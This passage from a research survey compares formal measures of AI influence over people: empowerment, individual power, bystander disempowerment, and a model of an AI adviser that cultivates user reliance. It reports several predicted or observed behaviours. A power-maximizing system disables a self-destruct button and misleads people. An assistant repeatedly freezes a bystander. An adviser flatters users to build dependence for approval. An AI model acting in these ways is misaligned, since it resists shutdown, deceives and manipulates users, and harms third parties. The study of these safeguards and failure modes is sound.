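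Capacity is slow to compute, so for tests with real users Du and colleagues replaced it with a rough measure of how varied the reachable states were. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train the assistant to raise the person's realised influence, which requires only samples of what the person does. But realised influence depends on variety in behavior, so an assistant could raise it by steering people into situations where they act more erratically, as long as different actions have different results.

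*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The information a programmer's next word carries about the future cannot exceed the word's entropy, so predictable text has little influence. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and leave the rest to the programmer. To train it, the researchers cut existing programs at random points. A language model then found the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and the assistant learned to write that much and stop.

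In a trial with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain part of the advantage.

However, the entropy is only an upper limit. The name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The trial shows that programmers liked an assistant that stops early, but it did not measure whether they had more control over the finished program.

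### Individual power

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone would want them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead propose individual power, a score of how well a person could attain each of a range of goals if they pursued it. This measure builds on one from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which also counts the effective number of goals within a person's reach.

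A goal here is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability for goal g, written C(g), is the probability that they would attain it, discounted for delay. Calculating it requires a model of how the person would act if they had that goal, including the mistakes they would make. The AI system's policy stays the same for every goal, because the system does not know which one the person has. Individual power combines the capabilities:

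Individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers all the candidate goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, of which the main ones are:

- **Neutrality:** no goal counts for more than another.
- **Unreachable goals:** adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
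- **Reliability:** moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- **Delay:** discounting every capability by the same factor does not change which of two situations gives more power.
- **Additivity:** if a person's situation consists of two unrelated parts, the power they have in each adds up.

Together with some technical conditions, the first two axioms make individual power depend on a sum with one term per goal. Reliability and delay require each term to be a power of C(g) with an exponent above 1, and additivity requires taking the logarithm of the sum. With an exponent of ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance of attaining any of four has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The axioms for capability itself allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

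To apply this to the constructed recommender, suppose the app adds a switch that lets each user choose between the neutral and the provocative post. The two candidate goals are ending up moderate and ending up extreme. The table omits discounting and uses ζ = 2. It also drops Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state, including the present one, satisfy at least one goal, so individual power can be negative.

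| What determines the post | Chance of ending up moderate, if that is the goal | Chance of ending up extreme, if that is the goal | User's empowerment over their opinion (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working switch | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.23 |
| Switch wired backwards | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.215 | −2.56 |
| Always neutral | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Always provocative | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.94 |

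Empowerment is the same for both switches because a backwards switch still gives the user two results to choose from. Individual power is much lower for the backwards switch if the user doesn't know about the wiring. If the model of the user assumed that the user would discover the wiring and adjust, individual power would return to 0.23.

In the last two rows, the neutral post scores higher only because its result is more certain, not because moderate opinions are better. If the provocative post made 90% of users extreme, the two rows would tie.

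Individual power also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. A person who can buy a red car or a blue one has 1 bit of individual power. If the designer lists five available shades of blue as separate goals, the same person has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximize individual power could exploit the choice of goals.

Including human error also changes how an assistant should behave. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With 2 options, they succeed 90% of the time and have 0.70 bits of individual power. With 8 options, they succeed 56% of the time and have 1.34 bits, the maximum. With 20 options, they succeed 32% of the time, and their power falls to 1.05 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would keep adding options past 8, because empowerment with k options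 is log₂ k, which always increases with k.

### Adding up power over many people

An AI system usually affects more than one person, so Heitzig and Potham's August 2026 proposal also combines individual power across a population:

Aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The sum now covers people, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. Its axioms include two that are common in welfare economics, namely that everyone counts equally and that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. A less common one is that adding an all-powerful person to the population does not change the result. The formula therefore measures how little power people lack, not how much they have in total.

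Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k people who start with 1 bit of power can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, for example, no amount of power given to three such people justifies taking away another person's only choice.

They acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but it is weak in a large population. With four others instead of three, raising each of them above 2 bits is enough to outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. With a million others, each needs to gain only about two millionths of a bit. Ensuring that no gain to a million others could outweigh that loss would require a ξ of about 20.

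Similar formulas then combine aggregate power over time and over uncertain futures, giving extra weight to periods and outcomes in which people have little power. The AI system favors actions that score well but does not always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure omits something important.

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a system would do in several simple situations. In one, a person makes a mistake in 10% of their commands, and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. The system would ask for confirmation once before obeying, which raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lose more through delay and mistaken refusals than it would gain by preventing mistakes.

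Other predictions are less reassuring. The system would usually let people pause it but would disable a self-destruct button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might also mislead people about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to attain. An auditor who checked only whether human power had risen would approve of both behaviors.

### A chain of bounds

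In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed how individual power relates to empowerment. The link is goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. For a given AI policy and a given model of the person,

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

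The floor is calculated from individual power. If there are N equally likely goals and no outcome satisfies two of them, it is

floor = log₂ N − H(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^(individual power) / N

H is the entropy function used earlier to calculate the recommender's empowerment. The floor is 0 if e is at least (N − 1)/N, the error rate of a random guess.

The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and e is the highest error rate consistent with their individual power. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain an observer who is rarely wrong can be, so goal revelation must be at least as high as the floor.

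The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the states that follow cannot contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit to them. Since people react to events along the way, the proof measures realised influence as directed information, as in closed-loop empowerment. The third inequality holds because, as noted earlier, realised influence cannot exceed empowerment.

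The working switch illustrates the chain. Suppose a user is equally likely to want either opinion and ζ is 1, the value that gives the highest floor. The average capability is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, so e is 0.25 and the floor is 0.189 bits. Goal revelation and realised influence are both 0.214 bits, and empowerment is 0.215 bits. The first two are equal because this user's goal completely determines how they set the switch. A user who set it by tossing a coin would have the same realised influence but zero goal revelation.

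Empowerment can also be high when realised influence and goal revelation are both zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. At each step, the person can try to enter a room, flip one of seven switches on a board, or wait. The AI system can either keep the board working and the doors locked, or open the doors and disable the board.

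| | Board works, doors locked | Doors open, board disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable histories | 8³ = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the desired room | 0 | 1 |

With the board working, the person can use one of seven switches or wait at each step, which gives eight distinguishable options. With the doors open, they can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. An assistant that maximized empowerment would lock the doors. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

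The example assumes that nobody cares about the board. If someone wanted a particular pattern of switches, locking the doors would suit them, but individual power calculated for the four rooms would not reflect this. Empowerment does not take people's goals into account, but this also means that calculating it does not depend on having listed them all.

Goal revelation can likewise be high when nobody attains their goal. Suppose a person has two possible goals and attains the one they pursue with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the same failure occurs whichever goal they had. Someone who observes the outcome can identify the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing the rest of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is scrambled so that pursuing either goal produces the other one's outcome, an observer who knows this can still identify the goal 90% of the time, and goal revelation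 remains 0.9 bits. But the person never attains their goal, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a second floor that a company could estimate from its logs:

floor = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and q is the share in which the outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. With q = 0.5, the working switch (p = 0.75) and the backwards switch (p = 0.25) both give 0.189 bits. An auditor therefore must check that p is greater than q before treating the result as favorable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, because that would make it unreliable as a measurement.

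### How often the measures agree

To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action's outcome probabilities were drawn at random. The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

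Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would pick the same one of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Most disagreements were also minor. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

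The researchers point out that these conditions were favorable. Every outcome was a candidate goal, so nothing resembled the useless board, and no interface was scrambled. The simulation therefore shows that the measures can differ even without those problems, but not how often they would differ in real products.

### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that gives its user more control may take control away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define bystander disempowerment as

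bystander's influence with a reference assistant − bystander's influence with the trained assistant

Influence here means realised influence over the next few steps, summed over an episode with later steps discounted. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence with it than with a reference assistant, which acted at random in the experiments.

The researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal square, which moved whenever they reached it. The assistant learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective took the bystander into account. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off.

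| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% arose because the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other objective estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant already accounted for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

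The remaining figures are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so we would expect a loss in about half the layouts even if the assistant affected the bystander only by chance. Only one of the eight figures, 96%, is far above that level. The comparison between objectives is stronger evidence, because an assistant with the same abilities disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts under one objective and 96% under the other.

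The choice of baseline matters here too. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained assistant would have done no harm.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

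### Can reachability measures miss the loss?

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach, can miss this kind of harm. A state may remain reachable for the bystander only because someone else takes them there, in which case the bystander's own actions no longer matter.

Relative reachability normally measures the assistant's own options, so a fairer test is to calculate it for a bystander. Suppose the bystander could choose between two rooms, but an assistant now tosses a coin to decide which room they end up in, whatever they do. The bystander's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. A yes-or-no test of reachability would show no change, because both rooms are still possible. Relative reachability also takes into account how likely the bystander is to reach each room. Their best chance of reaching each one has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the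 average penalty over the two rooms is 0.5.

In a single choice like this, losing all influence always reduces reachability. If we add up a person's best chance of reaching each possible outcome, the total is more than 1 when their actions make a difference and exactly 1 when they don't, so losing all influence must lower at least one of those chances.

The argument of Yang and colleagues does hold when the bystander can visit states in turn. Suppose the bystander could previously stay in their room or walk to the other at each step, but the assistant now carries them to the other room at every step. Each room is still one step from the other, so relative reachability gives no penalty, even though the bystander's empowerment has fallen from 1 bit per step to zero. Individual power also stays the same if the only goals on the list are to reach one room or the other, but it falls if the list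 also includes staying in a room.

The experiments do not test the argument, because the researchers never calculated a reachability measure. Several of the harms they describe, such as an assistant standing on the bystander's goal, also make squares harder to reach. In their formal analysis of bottlenecks, they assume that the bystander can reach fewer states than before.

Their estimate of influence could also miss the loss they describe. They calculate the estimate by simulating the next three steps with every other agent, including the assistant, moving at random. In the two-room example, the assistant keeps carrying the bystander, but the simulated assistant would do so only occasionally, so the bystander would appear to have kept much of their influence.

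### Disempowerment as an outcome

In *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of real chatbot use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition has little to do with the person's options. The researchers write that it "concerns outcomes, not capacities".

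In one example, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment, and the draft misrepresents their position. They are situationally disempowered, although they could still have written the comment themselves. Their individual power may even have increased, because they now have a quicker way to comment. Conversely, a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered, but can attain few goals.

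In the recommender example, a user with a working switch might choose the provocative post and come to believe a false conspiracy theory. Giving users that choice would not lower their measured individual power, but this user would be situationally disempowered.

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when the chatbot confirmed a delusion or a user handed over personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development.

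The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because people may not notice the problem or may never return to the chat to mention it. Most of the study's figures therefore describe the risk of disempowerment, even though the definition concerns outcomes.

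The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could rate a severe case as moderate and still count as agreeing.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect disempowerment could therefore mistake it for good service.

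## Influence that grows over repeated interactions

Most of the definitions so far treat one decision at a time, so they can miss an act that does little by itself but changes how much the next act can do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that formal work on incentives had been limited to a single agent making a single decision. One later piece of work extends incentives to several decisions, and another models an adviser whose messages make people more inclined to follow its later messages.

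### Incentives with several decisions

Carey uses the example of a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. An agent sets the first digit and then the second, and its utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because choosing anything other than 9 would lower utility from 1 to 0. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so the second decision has no such incentive.

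The answer therefore depends on the agent's policy for its other decisions. Carey distinguishes four versions of an incentive, from strongest to weakest:

- **A-pre-optimal:** it is present under every policy.
- **A-optimal:** it is present under every optimal policy.
- **E-optimal:** it is present under at least one optimal policy.
- **E-pre-optimal:** it is present under at least one policy.

Each version implies the next, because every optimal policy is a policy and at least one optimal policy exists. The lock satisfies the last three versions but not the first, since an agent could set the first digit to 8.

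A two-visit version of the constructed recommender can separate all four. On the first visit, the version A recommender can invite the user to join a group, which loses some clicks because the invitation takes up space. Everyone invited joins. On the second visit, the recommender chooses between the two posts, but only members react differently to the provocative post than to the neutral one. An invitation therefore lets the recommender gain 1.5 clicks on the second visit.

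| Case | When the second decision has an incentive on opinion | Strongest version present |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative post affects everyone, member or not | Under every policy | A-pre-optimal |
| Invitation costs 1 click | Under every optimal policy | A-optimal |
| Invitation costs 1.5 clicks | Under some optimal policies | E-optimal |
| Invitation costs 2 clicks | Only under policies that are not optimal | E-pre-optimal |

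An auditor who tested the second visit with invitations switched off would find no incentive in the last three cases. Yet the recommender in the second case would always send the invitation and then radicalize members. The E-optimal version is safer if training will find an optimal policy but nobody knows which one. If the system may be poorly trained, only the E-pre-optimal version covers every possibility.

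A causal influence diagram can still rule out some of these incentives by treating every other decision as a chance node and applying the single-decision path criterion. If there is no path, none of the four versions can be present. For example, the second decision cannot affect the first digit or the lock's correct combination, so there is no incentive on either for that decision.

Conversely, a path shows only that an E-pre-optimal incentive is possible, because a chance node's equation can represent any policy, including a bad one. The diagram is the same whether the invitation loses 1 click or 2. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives an exact graphical test, for diagrams with several decisions, of a different concept: whether an agent could benefit from observing a variable. It leaves instrumental control incentives to future work.

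### An adviser that can only talk

These incentives show whether an agent would benefit from later influence, but not how that influence builds up. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) proposes a model of an AI adviser that can only send messages. People may come to depend on such a system, even though it seems safe because they can always ignore it. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them once they prove reliable, and a year later may be unable to find the way alone.

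The first equation describes what happens in one round:

next state ~ (1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D(m)

With probability ε, the person follows the advice in message m, and the next state is determined according to D(m). With probability 1 − ε, the person does what they would have done anyway, and the next state is determined according to T₀.

The second equation describes how that fraction changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η(m) × (1 − ε)

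The number η(m) measures how strongly a message m builds reliance, for example through flattery. It is multiplied by 1 − ε, the part of behavior that does not yet follow the advice. The number δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If ε is 0.2, η(m) is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the new ε is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the adviser sends such messages in every round, ε approaches η(m) / (η(m) + δ), or about 0.67.

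A message can increase a person's reliance on the agent even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway. A test that checks whether each message changes the person's behavior would not flag that message.

### What a person can guarantee

Oberman defines power differently for the person and the adviser. A person's power is the value they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's policies of min over the adviser's messages of V

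V is the discounted total of what the person values, starting from state x. Repeating the calculation for every possible utility, with ε fixed, gives a family of guarantees. The adviser's power is the greatest shift it could cause from the person's default course. To measure a shift, one compares the discounted time the person spends on each action in each state with and without the adviser, and takes the largest difference in the probability of any event.

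Suppose a person chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard one without an adviser. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser can recommend the easy task, the person can guarantee an average of only 0.7 per day, so the adviser's power is 0.3. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, the person would get 1 per day but could still guarantee only 0.7. Oberman bases this measure on the republican idea that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does.

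Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals, because the person already has goals of their own.
2. It must measure the ability to change outcomes, not the good luck of having valuable ones.
3. The adviser's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
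4. Subtracting one value from another must give the loss in what the person can attain.

POWER, which averages an agent's best reward over many random goals, fails the first two. It fails the second because the recommender with only a neutral post had a POWER of 0.5 even though it had nothing to choose. Empowerment fails the fourth because a loss in bits does not measure how much less a person can get of what they want. For example, rewiring the switch backwards left the user's empowerment at 0.215 bits but made both opinions harder to attain.

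Under an assumption about the available messages, discussed below, Oberman proves that raising ε never reduces the adviser's power and never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever the person values. This guarantee falls by at most ε / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Whether an adviser would build reliance depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that it receives the user's approval, which has two parts:

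approval = q(m) + α × ε

The first part is for the content of the message, and the second reflects the assumption that people who rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or "cultivate", which earns c less approval now but raises ε by η × (1 − ε). The extra reliance brings more approval in every later round, so cultivating pays if

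c < γ × α × η × (1 − ε) / (1 − γ × (1 − δ))

The right-hand side is largest when ε is 0. Solving for γ at that point gives the threshold below which the adviser never cultivates:

γ* = c / (α × η + c × (1 − δ))

In Oberman's example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, so γ* is about 0.909. With a discount factor of 0.90, the adviser would eventually gain 0.09 from a first cultivating message, less than the 0.1 it would lose by sending it. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would gain 0.19, so it cultivates. Each further message adds less because less behavior is left to capture, and the adviser stops once ε reaches about 0.47. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would stop at about 0.90.

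If reliance fades, the adviser may never stop cultivating it, because it has to keep replacing the reliance that people lose. This happens in one of Oberman's computed cases, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Now suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and something resets ε to 0 at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a message that cultivates in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to pay off. It earns 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097, just under its cost, so the adviser never cultivates. A 16th round raises the total to 0.102, and the adviser cultivates once. Applying the same calculation to longer sessions shows how much influence it builds:

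| Rounds per session | Cultivating messages | Highest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 27 | 0.24 |
| No reset | 64 | 0.47 |

The switch between 15 and 16 rounds is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. The danger is greater in much longer relationships, and an evaluation of short conversations would not reveal it.

### Which safeguards limit the loss

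Oberman defines a person's loss as the sum of two parts, minus a credit for any help the adviser actually gives. The first part, displacement, is the loss from having already been steered by the adviser into a worse situation. The second is the guarantee the person loses in their present situation by following the advice. The credit can hide this second part in the total. For example, if the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person's total loss is zero even if ε is close to 1.

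The first safeguard is a limit certified once, at deployment. A developer verifies that ε, the fraction of behavior that follows advice, starts low, and requires that no message shift behavior by more than the current ε. Every message meets this requirement, because a message can act only through that fraction. But the adviser's messages also raise ε. Oberman proves that, whatever level below 1 the developer certified, for any loss short of the maximum there is a discount factor high enough that the loss eventually exceeds it. The certified level therefore cannot rule out a large loss, though the result does not show that every deployment leads to one.

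The checking in the proof is weak because the limit on each message rises with ε. A monitor that kept the original limit would still miss messages that only build reliance, but it would block messages that used too much of the resulting influence. That monitor would have to keep measuring ε during use, which makes it more like a cap.

A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation, perhaps by having people make a set share of their decisions without advice. The cap limits how much of the guarantee is lost, but the general bound on that loss is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, a person could lose at most 20, and the bound is 400 times the cap, so it is informative only for caps below 0.05. In the two-task example, the actual loss is 20 times the cap.

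Capping ε does not limit displacement. Suppose a person starts in a good state worth 1 per round, and the adviser keeps directing them towards a permanent bad state worth 0. With ε capped at 0.05, the chance that they are still in the good state after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In Oberman's version of this example, the person has only one possible action and so never had any control to lose, yet the index of loss eventually reaches its maximum. Displacement therefore measures lost welfare as well as lost power, which fits poorly with the second condition.

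The third safeguard, the reset, removes the agent's reason to build up influence over a person if sessions are short enough. It does not generally limit influence within a session, which can be high if the person already trusts the agent.

| Safeguard | Removes the reason to cultivate | Limits the lost guarantee | Limits displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit certified at deployment | No | No | No |
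| Cap on ε | Not if it leaves room to cultivate | Yes | No |
| Reset after at most 15 rounds, in the example | Yes | Not in general | No |

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but reliance is the user's habit, so erasing what the adviser remembers about a user need not make that user less trusting. A better way to get the intended effect may be to train the adviser only on approval within a session, so that training does not reward it for reliance that carries over to the next. *MONA* applies the same idea to individual steps.

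### Echoes and fallbacks

The proof that more reliance always means less power for the person requires what Oberman calls the echo condition. For anything the person could do, the adviser must have some message, or random mix of messages, that directs the same action and has the same results. Without this condition, greater compliance can hurt the adviser. Suppose the adviser can only say "do B" but wants the person to choose A, which the person would choose anyway. The more the person complies, the less the adviser gets what it wants.

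If the echo condition fails, the person's guarantee can also rise with compliance. Suppose a driver's own route is worth 0.6 and a navigation app can recommend only routes worth at least 0.8. The driver's guarantee rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as ε rises from 0 to 1. The echo condition is realistic for a chatbot that can write any text, as Oberman argues, but less realistic for a system that chooses from a vetted list. These results do not cover restricting the list as a safeguard.

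The other restriction is that people who do not follow the advice ignore what it says. A driver told to turn left can turn left or take the route they had in mind, but cannot infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who could make such inferences would have at least as strong a guarantee, so the upper bounds on loss still hold but may be too high. The two guarantees are equal when ε is 0, because the worst-case adviser reveals nothing useful, and when ε is 1, because the person's own plan never takes effect. It is an open problem whether the guarantee for someone who makes such inferences always falls as ε rises between those points.

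This restriction also means that advice in the model can help only by being followed. In reality, a second opinion can help someone notice a mistake in their own plan even if they reject the recommendation.

### Does reliance grow with use?

In the second equation, ε depends on the style of the messages, not on whether the advice was good. Oberman intends this as a worst case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people actually respond. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

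When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. An assumption that ignores the quality of advice is therefore reasonable where people rarely find out whether the advice was right, but not where they find out quickly.

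The experiments give less support to the idea that reliance starts low and grows. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. If that is typical, an adviser has less to gain from cultivating reliance, but the person's guarantee is already weak at the start, and a developer could not assume that ε starts near zero.

Longer studies have found mixed results. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which five weeks of assigned use produced no measurable rise in self-reported dependency, although one group became more attached to the AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that sustained exposure had a larger effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close an AI seemed to people.

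*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides the best evidence that the style of messages matters. In the study, 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI, for three weeks. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a single shift than steady growth. None of these longer studies measured ε directly, because seeking advice is not the same as following it.

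The assumption that reliance raises approval is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received higher ratings, which fits the assumption, but users may simply have liked agreeable answers. The researchers also found that such conversations became more common over time, though this could reflect changes in who uses the chatbot rather than individuals becoming more reliant.

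### When a longer horizon helps

In this model, cultivating lowers approval now but brings a benefit later, so an adviser with a longer horizon always has more reason to do it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that a longer horizon can also weaken the incentive to influence users. Clickbait brings an immediate gain but erodes users' trust, so it is optimal for a system with a one-step horizon but not for one with a longer horizon. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

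For example, suppose a provocative post brought 1.5 extra clicks today but reduced clicks by 0.5 on each later visit because the user trusted the recommender less. Without discounting, a recommender that counted two later visits would gain 0.5 clicks overall by showing the post, while one that counted four would lose 0.5. Shortening the horizon to prevent an adviser from cultivating reliance could therefore encourage this other kind of influence. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

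### Losing the skill to act alone

Oberman's model assumes that what a person could do without advice stays fixed. But people may lose skills they stop using, and Oberman acknowledges that this would add a loss that neither a cap nor a reset bounds. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this process without assuming that the AI has any reason to build reliance. A person's skill rises when they do tasks themselves and decays when they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's results are better than their own, and less when the AI's results are worse.

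With skill and delegation both measured from 0 to 1, the equations are

rate of change of skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θ is the person's skill, θₐ is the AI's skill and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and κ sets how fast the person adjusts their delegation. The squared terms are the person's and the AI's expected errors.

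Small differences at the start can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose Δ is 2 and two people are both as skilled as the AI, at 0.5. The person who starts by delegating 30% of tasks gains skill, delegates less and approaches full skill, while the person who starts at 40% loses skill, delegates more and ends up doing almost nothing alone. At this skill level, the initial delegation rate that separates the two outcomes is one third. A more capable AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to skill loss. Its help can improve results for a while even when the person would eventually have done better without it.

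Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show qualitative patterns, not to predict how much skill a real person will lose. Still, the model suggests that a cap on delegation might help more than Oberman concedes. If the second person could never delegate more than 20% of tasks, their skill would settle at no less than 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.67.

Skill loss also makes the choice of baseline important. Suppose someone who could once earn 1 per day alone can now earn only 0.4, and follows harmful advice half the time, so they are guaranteed only 0.2 per day. Compared with their original ability, they have lost 0.8. An auditor who used their current unassisted ability as the baseline would report a loss of only 0.2.

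## Where the definitions disagree and which disagreements matter for safety

Two auditors who accept the same equations for a system can still disagree about whether it has influence if they use different definitions. Applying the main definitions to the same cases shows where they disagree. Two of the cases below are new.

In the first new case, an "idle" recommender could change opinions but never does. Its posts affect opinions as before, and clicks depend only on the post. The neutral post now gets 4 clicks and the provocative post still gets 3.8, so the recommender always shows the neutral one.

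In the second, an activist uploads a video that will leave 60% of users extreme if it stays in their feeds. The recommender does nothing, which brings 3.8 clicks, while hiding the video would bring 2.3 and leave 10% of users extreme. Opinions do not affect clicks. The equations are the same as version B's, but the two options have new names and the harmful one now counts as inaction.

### One table of verdicts

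The bad outcome in the table is an extreme opinion or a bank run. Impact is the rise in its probability, in percentage points, compared with inaction. Inaction means staying silent for the oracles, showing the neutral post for all but the last recommender, and leaving the video up for the last one. The last column gives the share of bad outcomes that the agent's choice actually caused.

| Case | Empowerment (bits) | Instrumental control incentive | Impact relative to inaction | Actual causation |
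|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, version A | 0.215 | Yes | +50 | 83% |
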